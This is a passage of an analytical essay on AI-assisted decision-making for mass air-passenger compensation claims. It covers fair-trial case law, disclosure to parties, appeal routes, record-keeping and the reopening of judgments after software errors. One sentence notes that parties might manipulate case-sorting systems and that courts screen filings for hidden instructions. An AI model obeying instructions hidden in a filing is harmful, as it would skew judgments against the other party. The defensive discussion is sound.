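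Satterthwaite notes that wealthy parties who are often in court can train software on their own settlement data, and that some tools predict how individual judges will rule. Airlines have the same advantage over passengers. In 2019, France banned the use of such analytics to predict individual judges' practices. The Paris Bar gave sole practitioners and two-person firms free or subsidised access to legal AI tools. Courts can help more directly by publishing their judgments in passenger claims in full, so that passengers can look up how courts have ruled, as the airlines' lawyers already know.

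Article 6 requires that each side be able to present its case without a substantial disadvantage, though not that their lawyers be equally good. In *Dombo Beheer*, a company and a bank disagreed about an oral agreement between their representatives. The Dutch courts allowed the bank's representative to testify but not the company's. Software could create a similar imbalance by treating the airline's log as verified data and the passenger's photograph of the arrivals board as an allegation. The program should label both as evidence from a party. The judge may also need to ask the airline for the slot messages, since the passenger cannot obtain them.

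When a company sues over an assigned claim, the company has the right to be heard as a party, and the passenger is at most a witness. She may know something about the gate or a missing pilot that the company's template leaves out. If the judge needs that information, the court should contact her, even though this interrupts a uniform batch of cases.

#### People without digital access

Under the German Act, a judge can order the parties in passenger cases to use digital input systems where these exist. Parties without a lawyer are exempt and can still submit documents in the ordinary way. Mielke considers this reasonable and rejects the objection that the procedure forces other defendants to go digital, arguing that any airline could otherwise block it.

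The exemption does not help someone who wants to start an online claim but lacks the required electronic identity card and user account. She can sue on paper in the ordinary procedure, but must advance 40 euros more in court fees. The loser normally pays the fees in the end, but for a 400-euro claim the difference is a tenth of the amount claimed. Rewarding people for saving the court work is a legitimate aim, but the discount also makes access more expensive for those least able to file online.

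Speed can have the same effect. If software processes a company's structured data in two days and a handwritten letter waits three months for someone to type it in, the court treats the two claimants differently without anyone having decided to. The court should record the time to judgment by method of filing and assign staff to the slower group. Satterthwaite asks states to maintain or improve non-digital access to justice. In a passenger court, this includes a telephone number, a counter where staff help with the form, and letters in language that people understand. Passengers are often foreigners, so translation matters. AI can make translation much cheaper, but it is less reliable for languages with little text online.

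### What to tell the parties, and when

Under the AI Act, courts will have to tell people when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Courts should do so before judgment, while the parties can still correct errors such as a wrong arrival time.

| Time | Information |
|---|---|
| Permanently, on the court's website | Which systems the court uses, for which claims, who supplies them and how often audits have found errors |
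| With the court's first letter | What the software will do in this case and how to ask for a hearing or report that the case is unusual |
| Before the decision | The facts and arguments that the software has recorded, any outside sources and a deadline for corrections |
| In the judgment | Whether software proposed the result, and the data on which the decision rests |

The third row takes the most time. Allowing a week for corrections delays a judgment that would otherwise be ready, but the parties may catch mistakes that a hurried reviewer would miss. For an undisputed delay of 220 minutes, a single page is enough.

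If the court publishes its sorting rules and standard paragraphs, parties can adapt their pleadings to them. Satterthwaite warns that sophisticated users could manipulate systems for sorting cases. However, lawyers already write with published case law in mind, and an airline with thousands of cases would probably work out the rules anyway, so secrecy would mainly disadvantage passengers. The court can keep a few technical checks confidential, such as searches for hidden instructions.

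The public also needs some of this information. In the online procedure, the court can send the judgment to the parties instead of pronouncing it. legalblog.ie's *Civil Decision* describes a Russian case, *Ryakib Biryukov* (2008), in which the court read out only the result and the public had no access to the reasons, contrary to Article 6. Publishing anonymised judgments would avoid this problem and let outsiders notice when many of them contain the same mistaken paragraph.

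International guidance favours openness. Under the ethical charter that the Council of Europe's CEPEJ adopted in 2018, people should be told if AI has already processed their case and have the right to object, so that a court hears the case directly. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, which had 16 signatories in July 2025 according to Satterthwaite, provides for giving people the information they need to contest decisions substantially informed by AI. UNESCO's 2025 guidelines for courts and tribunals include transparency, auditability and human oversight among their fifteen principles. Satterthwaite asks for key information about judicial AI systems to be made public so that people can challenge them.

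#### Must a judge disclose help with drafting?

This guidance does not settle whether an individual judgment must disclose the use of AI. Many judges would object to such a duty because they answer for every sentence they sign, and they do not tell the parties which paragraphs a clerk drafted or which earlier judgment served as a template. Under the guidance for England and Wales, judges are not generally obliged to describe the research or preparatory work behind a judgment. Disclosure might also invite appeals from losing parties who have no other complaint. A label such as "written with AI" would not distinguish a corrected comma from wholesale adoption of the software's result.

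However, a clerk works for one court and makes individual mistakes, while a program can repeat the same mistake in thousands of judgments. Parties who don't know about the program cannot recognise the pattern. A party also has little chance of showing that a judge merely signed a draft if nobody admits there was one. Trust is another reason for disclosure. In a 2025 decision on judges' use of AI, quoted by Satterthwaite, Pakistan's Supreme Court tied the legitimacy of justice to the belief that "a fellow human has truly listened, understood and acted with conscience". People who later discover undisclosed software may stop believing this even if the judge did listen.

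A better rule would make disclosure depend on what the software contributed. Judges should not have to disclose help with spelling, layout or the wording of reasons they have already worked out, just as they need not disclose a colleague's stylistic advice. They should disclose a proposed result, an assessment of a party's argument and any fact from outside the file, because each of these can change who wins. Summaries are the difficult case. Satterthwaite points out that a summary which omits part of the evidence may lead the judge to disregard that evidence, so a summary can influence the result more than a finished draft. If the parties have already seen and corrected the summary, disclosing it separately in the judgment adds little.

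In mass claims the court can make most of these disclosures itself by issuing the same notice in every case of a given class. Individual judges then do not have to disclose that they used the software, and no judgment is made to look less trustworthy than another. A judge needs to add a disclosure only when using a tool that the notice does not cover, as the judge in Gelderland did.

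## Giving an appeal that corrects errors

Telling the parties what the software contributed helps them only if someone can still change the result. Suppose the program in the Greek case mistakes a UTC arrival time for local time, and the judge adopts its draft and rejects the claim because the flight appeared to be only 40 minutes late. The passenger knows that she landed 220 minutes late. If an authority had made this mistake, she could normally challenge its decision in court, but she usually cannot appeal a German court's judgment on 400 euros.

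### Full jurisdiction

The European Court of Human Rights allows an authority to decide a case first if a court can provide a fair trial afterwards. *Albert and Le Compte v. Belgium* (1983) concerned two doctors disciplined by their professional association. The Court held that such a body need not meet every requirement of Article 6 if its decisions can be challenged in a court that does, and that has full jurisdiction to examine the facts and the law afresh.

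*Öztürk v. Germany* (1984) applied the same idea to mass proceedings. An administrative authority had fined a motorist 60 marks after he drove into a parked car. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that a state may have good reason to keep large numbers of minor traffic offences out of its courts, provided that anyone fined can still take the case to court. On this reasoning, a legislature could let an authority use software to decide 10,000 passenger claims without a hearing, as long as every losing party could have a court decide the claim again.

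Courts cannot use this argument for their own judgments. In *De Cubber v. Belgium* (1984), a judge had sat on the panel that tried a man whose case he had earlier investigated, and the government pointed out that an appeal court had since reheard the case. The Strasbourg court replied that the more lenient approach was meant for administrative and professional bodies. An ordinary court has to satisfy Article 6 at first instance. A higher court can sometimes repair a violation, for instance by quashing the judgment because of it, but a first-instance court may not rely on this.

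Even for authorities, the argument depends on what the later court can do. In *Tsfayo v. the United Kingdom* (2006), a woman had applied late for housing benefit. A review board that included councillors from the council that would have paid her did not believe her explanation. The High Court could correct legal errors but could not hear her and decide whether she was telling the truth. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation because the deciding issue was a simple question of fact that required no special expertise.

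Review of legality was enough in *Bryan v. the United Kingdom* (1995), where a planning inspector had first held an inquiry with many of the safeguards of a court. No such inquiry precedes an automated decision. If an authority replaces its officials with software, the court that reviews its decisions therefore probably needs wider powers than before.

Austrian civil procedure shows how a narrower review could affect passengers. According to JUSLINE's *§ 501 ZPO* (2026), a party can appeal a judgment on up to 2,700 euros only for nullity (grave procedural defects) or an error of law, so a passenger normally cannot appeal because the court misread an arrival time. Article 6 allows Austria to limit appeals from its courts in this way because it does not guarantee an appeal in civil cases. But if the same limit applied to the only court that reviews an automated administrative decision, nobody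 could correct the arrival time.

Fees and deadlines can also make full jurisdiction worthless. In *Kreuz v. Poland* (2001), the Strasbourg court found a violation because Poland had demanded a court fee about as high as an average annual salary. Few fees are that high, but even a modest one deters people with a 250-euro claim. A one-month deadline is short if the decision arrives in an electronic mailbox that the passenger opened only for this claim and has not checked since.

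Enforcing a decision before a court has reviewed it can do harm that a later judgment does not undo. In *Janosevic v. Sweden* (2002), a Swedish taxi operator asked the tax authority to reconsider a large tax bill with surcharges. The authority took nearly three years to do so and kept enforcing the bill in the meantime. He went bankrupt before any court had examined it. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that an authority could impose the surcharges, but found that Sweden had denied him effective access to a court.

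### How few errors an appeal corrects

A court exercises full jurisdiction only when someone appeals. In the earlier run of 10,000 proposed decisions, reviewers missed 180 errors. If one in ten of these errors leads to an appeal and every appeal succeeds, 18 are corrected and 162 stand. The error rate falls from 1.8 to 1.62 percent. The court would get the same result without appeals if its reviewers caught 46 percent of the original 300 errors instead of 40 percent.

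Appeals can also introduce a bias that the software did not have. Suppose 90 of the 180 errors hurt airlines and 90 hurt passengers. If airlines successfully appeal 16 of theirs and passengers only two, 74 errors against airlines remain and 88 against passengers. The software was neutral on average, but the remaining errors cost passengers 5,600 euros more than they cost airlines. Judging by the court's appeal statistics, however, the software would seem to hurt mainly airlines.

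Nobody knows how often people actually challenge decisions made by this kind of procedure. The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026), a review of evaluations in the United Kingdom, found no study of the effects on people whose cases an AI-assisted process had sorted, advised on or decided. The planned evaluation of Germany's online procedure may not fill this gap. Mielke's list of what evaluators were to examine under the bill includes use, accessibility, costs and benefits, but not wrong judgments or appeals.

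Challenges are much more valuable if the court treats each one as a possible sign of errors in other files. Suppose 100 of the 180 errors come from the same time zone fault. If one in ten of the people affected complains, independently of the others, at least one of the 100 will almost certainly do so. A court that then corrects all 100, plus eight of the 80 unrelated errors, leaves 72 errors uncorrected, compared with 162 if it corrects only the files that people challenge. To do this, it needs records good enough to find the rest of the 100 and the legal power to change those decisions.

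### Three ways to challenge a result

The left and right columns describe existing law. The middle column describes a possible design, which would need new legislation before a German court could use it.

| | Objection, as in the European order for payment | Fresh decision by another person | Appeal to a higher court, as in Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The defendant objects, without having to give reasons | Either party asks and names the mistake | A loss above the threshold, or leave from the first court |
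| Cost | Usually nothing for the objection, but the loser pays for the proceedings that follow | Nothing | 160 euros in court fees for a 400-euro claim, plus a lawyer |
| Deadline | 30 days from service | One month | One month to appeal, two months to give grounds |
| What the second decision-maker sees | The claim and the parties' new pleadings | The parties' documents, without the proposal or the first result | The first judgment, the file and the grounds of appeal |
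| Does the first result bind meanwhile? | No | No | Usually, because the winner can enforce it provisionally |

#### An objection that cancels the result

The European order for payment is for cross-border claims, such as one by a passenger in Cologne against an Irish airline. The claimant fills in a form, and the EU regulation expressly allows an automated procedure to check whether the claim appears to be founded. If the defendant objects in time, ordinary proceedings follow unless the claimant has asked for the case to end if there is an objection. If the defendant does not object in time, the order becomes enforceable throughout the EU except Denmark.

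In *Flight Refund* (C-94/14), a company that had bought a passenger's claim for a late flight from Newark to London obtained such an order against Lufthansa for 600 euros from a Hungarian notary. Lufthansa objected that another airline had operated the flight, and it needed only a short form to stop the order. Naming the wrong airline is the kind of error a program makes when it takes the operating airline from the flight number.

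The objection works because the party harmed by failing to object is the defendant, here a company with a legal department. A claimant whose application fails cannot appeal, but she loses little because she can still bring the same claim in another procedure. If a legislature used the same design for automated *rejections*, a passenger who overlooked a letter would lose her claim for good.

German default judgments already come with a similar safeguard, but it protects only the airline. An airline that has ignored a claim can object within two weeks of receiving the judgment, whatever the sum, and an admissible objection returns the case to where it stood before the default. If the airline is silent but the judge rejects the claim because the program has calculated a delay of 40 minutes, the result is an ordinary judgment against the passenger, and the appeal threshold applies. Unanswered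 claims are the safest class for proposed decisions as long as the program proposes payment. If it proposes rejection, a judge should decide the claim without seeing the proposal.

Because objecting requires so little, an airline could program its software to object to every order for payment. The order-for-payment stage would then add a month to each case. The court can detect this within weeks by counting objections per airline, and should then send claims against that airline directly to ordinary proceedings.

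#### A fresh decision

For most passenger claims, the best appeal would be a fresh decision by a second judge who has not seen the proposed result. That judge would not be anchored by the proposal, as the first may have been, and neither party would have to pay for a lawyer. If the parties in 5 percent of the 10,000 files asked for a fresh decision, and each took 20 minutes, the court would need about 167 hours, a third of the 500 hours it spends giving every draft a three-minute review.

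Even if the court hides the first result, a judge who knows that the passenger asked for the fresh decision knows that she lost. The file should therefore omit who asked, and the court should mix these files with others from its audit sample, so that a fresh decision does not by itself suggest a mistake. The party's explanation of the mistake can also reveal the first result, so a neutral clerk could reword it, for example from "the court used the wrong landing time" to "please check the landing time".

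Someone who won 250 euros but wants 400 might hesitate to ask for a fresh decision if the second judge could award nothing. A rule that the fresh decision may not leave that person worse off would remove the risk, unless the other side has also asked for one. A fresh decision is still seriously limited because the second judge works at the same court and may share its mistaken view of the law, which only a higher court can correct.

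### Can one passenger appeal?

An appeal from a German local court goes to the regional court, where the appellant needs a lawyer, according to RAK Sachsen's *Lösungshinweise Abschnitt B II* (2017), a set of model answers for law office trainees. The table gives the time limits, and Jura Online's *Berufungsklausur Gutachten und Zweckmäßigkeit* notes that both run from service of the judgment. Appeals in the online procedure follow the general rules.

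An appeal without leave is possible only if the appellant's loss exceeds a fixed sum. For many years this was 600 euros. A reform described by the lawyer Dirk Lindloff raised it to 1,000 euros from 1 January 2026. A single passenger's claim for 250, 400 or 600 euros is too small. Even the old limit excluded all three sums, because the loss had to exceed 600 euros and interest does not count.

Courts apply the limit strictly. In a decision of 24 March 2026 published by Omnilex (2026), the Federal Court of Justice dealt with a defendant whose loss the regional court had valued at 500 euros. The old limit still applied to his case, so his appeal was inadmissible and it no longer mattered whether the local court had decided correctly.

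Several passengers can exceed the limit together by suing in one case. Three people claiming 400 euros each have 1,200 euros at stake and can appeal if they lose everything. Two have 800 euros at stake, which was enough before the reform but no longer is. Four passengers on a short flight have exactly 1,000 euros at stake and cannot appeal, because the amount must be higher than that. A claims company that combines assigned claims can therefore appeal where a passenger suing alone could not, and the airline can also appeal if it loses such a case.

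The other route is leave to appeal. The local court must grant it if the case is of fundamental importance, or if a higher court's decision is necessary to develop the law or keep case law uniform. The regional court is bound by the leave. A party cannot separately challenge a refusal by the local court.

If a local court's judgment doesn't mention leave to appeal, leave counts as refused. Drafting software with no field for leave will therefore produce drafts that refuse it by default. The judge should have to decide whether to grant leave in each contested case, and software can help. If two judges in Cologne have reached opposite results on the same kind of restriction, a search of the court's own rulings will find the conflict, which is a reason to grant leave.

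Two smaller remedies remain for the Greek passenger. The court can correct an obvious slip at any time, for example if the reasons award 400 euros and the order says 40, but not a judge's reliance on the wrong arrival time. She can also complain to the same court that it violated her right to be heard, within two weeks of learning of the violation. This complaint may succeed if the judge overlooked her statement that she landed at 17:40, but it will fail if the judge read the statement and wrongly accepted the arrival time in the database.

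### Cases that develop the law

A local court can also ask the EU courts what the passenger regulation means. Since October 2024 these questions normally go to the General Court, and the Court of Justice can review the answer in exceptional cases, as it did for a question about air traffic control restrictions. Most judgments on passenger claims cannot be appealed, so the duty to refer open questions often falls on a local judge deciding a 400-euro claim. The judge need not refer a question if the answer is already settled or beyond reasonable doubt.

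That judge has three lawful ways to deal with an open question. The judge can refer it directly to the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, which delays the case by a year or more, or grant leave to appeal, which passes it to the regional court. The third way, by far the quickest, is to conclude that the answer is beyond reasonable doubt, and a fluent draft makes that conclusion look more reasonable than it may be.

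Software could unintentionally reduce the number of references. Suppose one in a thousand of Cologne's 12,562 suits in the first half of 2026, or about 13, raised a new legal question. If the program puts nine of them in an existing category, such as air traffic control, the judge sees nine more drafts on that subject and only four cases that look unusual. The average error rate hardly changes, but the court loses most of its opportunities to refer.

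Airlines can also reduce these opportunities by paying a passenger whose case might produce an unfavourable ruling. Since October 2024, Germany's Federal Court of Justice has been able to answer an important legal question even if the parties settle, but only in a case already pending before it, and passenger claims rarely reach it. If a court recorded which legal questions went undecided because the airline paid shortly before judgment, it would at least know where the law has stopped developing, and it could grant leave to appeal more readily in the next case on the same point.

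Automation could, however, give judges more time to write careful references, because they would spend less on unanswered claims. A program that compares thousands of pleadings can find the clearest case to refer. For example, a question about the order in which an airline must rebook passengers is easier to answer if the facts are undisputed. Courts and the ministries that set their budgets will decide whether to use the time in this way.

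### Explanations and the wish to appeal

Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin tested how explanations affect people who lose. According to the ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (10 November 2026), they asked 859 adults in the UK to imagine an unfavourable court decision made with the help of AI. One group received no explanation, another learned how the AI worked, and a third learned how it had reached its recommendation.

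| Measure, on a seven-point scale | Without an explanation | With an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the process was reliable | 2.82 | 4.22 |
| Emotional confidence in the process | 2.72 | 3.60 |
| Intention to appeal | 5.26 | 4.46 (how the AI worked), 4.33 (how it reached the result) |

Even with an explanation, the average intention to appeal stayed above 4, the midpoint of the scale. These participants had lost nothing and faced no fee, form or deadline. Real passengers would appeal far less often than such answers suggest, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

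Earlier experiments had similar results. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* used a mock version of a system that the Dutch police operate. In the first of its two experiments, with 717 participants, any explanation increased trust and made people more likely to follow the system's recommendation. *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, by Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, found that people regard proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than proceedings before a human judge. A hearing and a decision that people could understand narrowed the gap.

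None of this means that explained decisions are better. The Dublin participants imagined an unfavourable decision, which may be right or wrong. The researchers attribute 61 to 72 percent of the link between explanations and trust to a feeling of being respected. A courteous explanation can give that feeling to someone whose claim the court has wrongly rejected, so that she still trusts the court despite losing the 400 euros she was owed.

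If appeals fall by half after a court introduces explanations, the court cannot tell from the drop alone whether this is a good result. The figures below are invented and continue the run with 180 errors.

| Explanation | Justified challenges | Unjustified challenges | Errors that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 200 | 162 |
| General reassurance about the system | 9 | 100 | 171 |
| The facts used, and what would change the result | 54 | 55 | 126 |

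Both explanations reduce the number of challenges from 218 to 109. The reassuring one, such as a paragraph about careful human oversight, discourages everyone equally and leaves nine more errors uncorrected. The factual one, such as "The program used 14:40 as your arrival time", lets people with a good case recognise it and leads many of the others to give up.

That paragraph may not even reassure anyone. *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* found that explanations and the possibility of contesting a decision made people regard it as fairer, but found no evidence that human oversight had the same effect. A court can test its letters by randomly sending each recipient one of two versions and comparing how many *justified* challenges each version produces. It needs the errors found in its audit sample to know how many justified challenges it should have received.

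### Records for an appeal

The second decision-maker can correct a fact only if the file shows where it came from. For the Greek case, the record should contain:

- the parties' original documents, including any that the program could not open
- each fact the program used, with its source, and a copy of any database entry as it stood that day, because flight databases change
- the version of the software and of the legal rules, and for a language model also its settings and instructions
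- the proposed result, the judge's own answer to the contested question, and what the judge changed
- the summary the parties received and their corrections

The German Code of Civil Procedure excludes drafts of judgments and preparatory work from the parties' access to the file, to protect judges' deliberations. The program's proposed decision closely resembles a draft, so the passenger could be unable to see the only document showing that the program confused two time zones.

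The court can avoid much of this conflict by dividing the record. A data sheet with the facts, sources and software version goes into the ordinary file, where both parties and any later judge can read it. The draft text and the log of the judge's clicks stay confidential. If a party has concrete reasons to think that the judge signed the draft without reviewing it, a judge from another chamber could examine the log and report whether it shows a review. This would also need legislation, because nobody may currently inspect a German judge's deliberations for that purpose.

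How long records are kept matters as much as what they contain. The Act on the online procedure, as the Bundestag passed it in November 2025, provides for a communication platform that logs when the court makes a document available and when the recipient retrieves it. These logs will help with disputes about deadlines, but the operator must delete the platform's data no later than when the case becomes final. The documents go into the electronic court file.

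If those documents are plain PDFs, the court will still have every judgment but will have to search them by hand. Finding all cases with a Greek arrival time among 10,000 files would take 500 hours at three minutes per file. With the data sheets in structured form, it takes one query. The AI Act requires courts to keep logs for six months, which is too short for this purpose, because the flight behind the October 2026 ruling took place more than three years earlier, in July 2023.

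### Reopening every affected case

Suppose a fresh decision in one case reveals that the program has used the wrong time zone for Greek airports for two months. The data sheets show that 1,200 decisions depend on the faulty rule. The court reruns them with the corrected rule, and in 150 the delay rises above the threshold. A judge checks these 150, because some claims may still fail for another reason, such as a storm that nobody needed to assess when the delay seemed to be 40 minutes. The other 1,050 results stay the same.

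An authority can usually correct such decisions on its own initiative. German social security law requires it to withdraw an unlawful refusal of benefits even after the deadline for challenging the refusal has passed, and to pay up to four years of arrears. Under *Kühne & Heitz* (C-453/00), EU law can also require an authority to reconsider a final decision that a court of last instance upheld on a mistaken reading of EU law. Among other conditions, national law must allow the authority to reopen the decision, and the person affected must have complained promptly after learning of the mistake.

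Courts are far more restricted in correcting errors, since a final judgment settles the dispute even if it is wrong. The Court of Justice confirmed in *Kapferer* (C-234/04) that EU law does not require a national court to reopen a final judgment that turns out to breach EU law. German law allows reopening for a short list of reasons, such as forged evidence or the discovery of a decisive document. The list includes neither a fault in the court's own software nor a later change in the case law.

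There are good reasons for finality. An airline has to close its accounts at some point, and a passenger who won 400 euros two years ago has probably spent the money. If every new ruling reopened old cases, the October 2026 judgment alone could have sent thousands of files back to courts that were already overloaded, and parties would have less reason to present their whole case the first time.

These reasons apply less well to a programming error. A new ruling changes what judges think the law is, and people accept that earlier cases followed the older view. But when the program used the wrong time zone, no judge ever thought that a flight landing at 17:40 had landed at 14:40. The court can also identify the people affected without waiting for them to complain, and recalculating their cases takes little time.

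A legislature that permits proposed decisions in courts should therefore add a narrow ground for reopening. Reopening could be allowed only if the software supplied a wrong fact or applied a rule that no judge had approved, the error changed the result, and the court discovers it within, say, three years. The court would then have to write to everyone affected, enclosing the corrected calculation and a form that needs only a signature. Requiring passengers to apply on their own would bring back the 10 percent problem.

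Judgments in favour of passengers could also be reopened, however. If the fault had overstated delays instead of understating them, 150 passengers would have to return money they had received in good faith, and a court would have to pursue any who did not repay it. A state fund would avoid this by compensating the party that wrongly lost, whether passenger or airline, without changing the judgment or taking anything from the winner. Paying 150 claims of 400 euros would cost 60,000 euros, about an eighth of the 500,000 euros assumed earlier for building and running the system.

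Such a fund requires a statute, because existing liability rules would rarely help. In Germany, the state is liable for a wrong judgment only if the judge committed a criminal offence. EU law also makes the state liable when a court of last instance manifestly breaches EU law, but a passenger would have to prove this in a second lawsuit over the same 400 euros.
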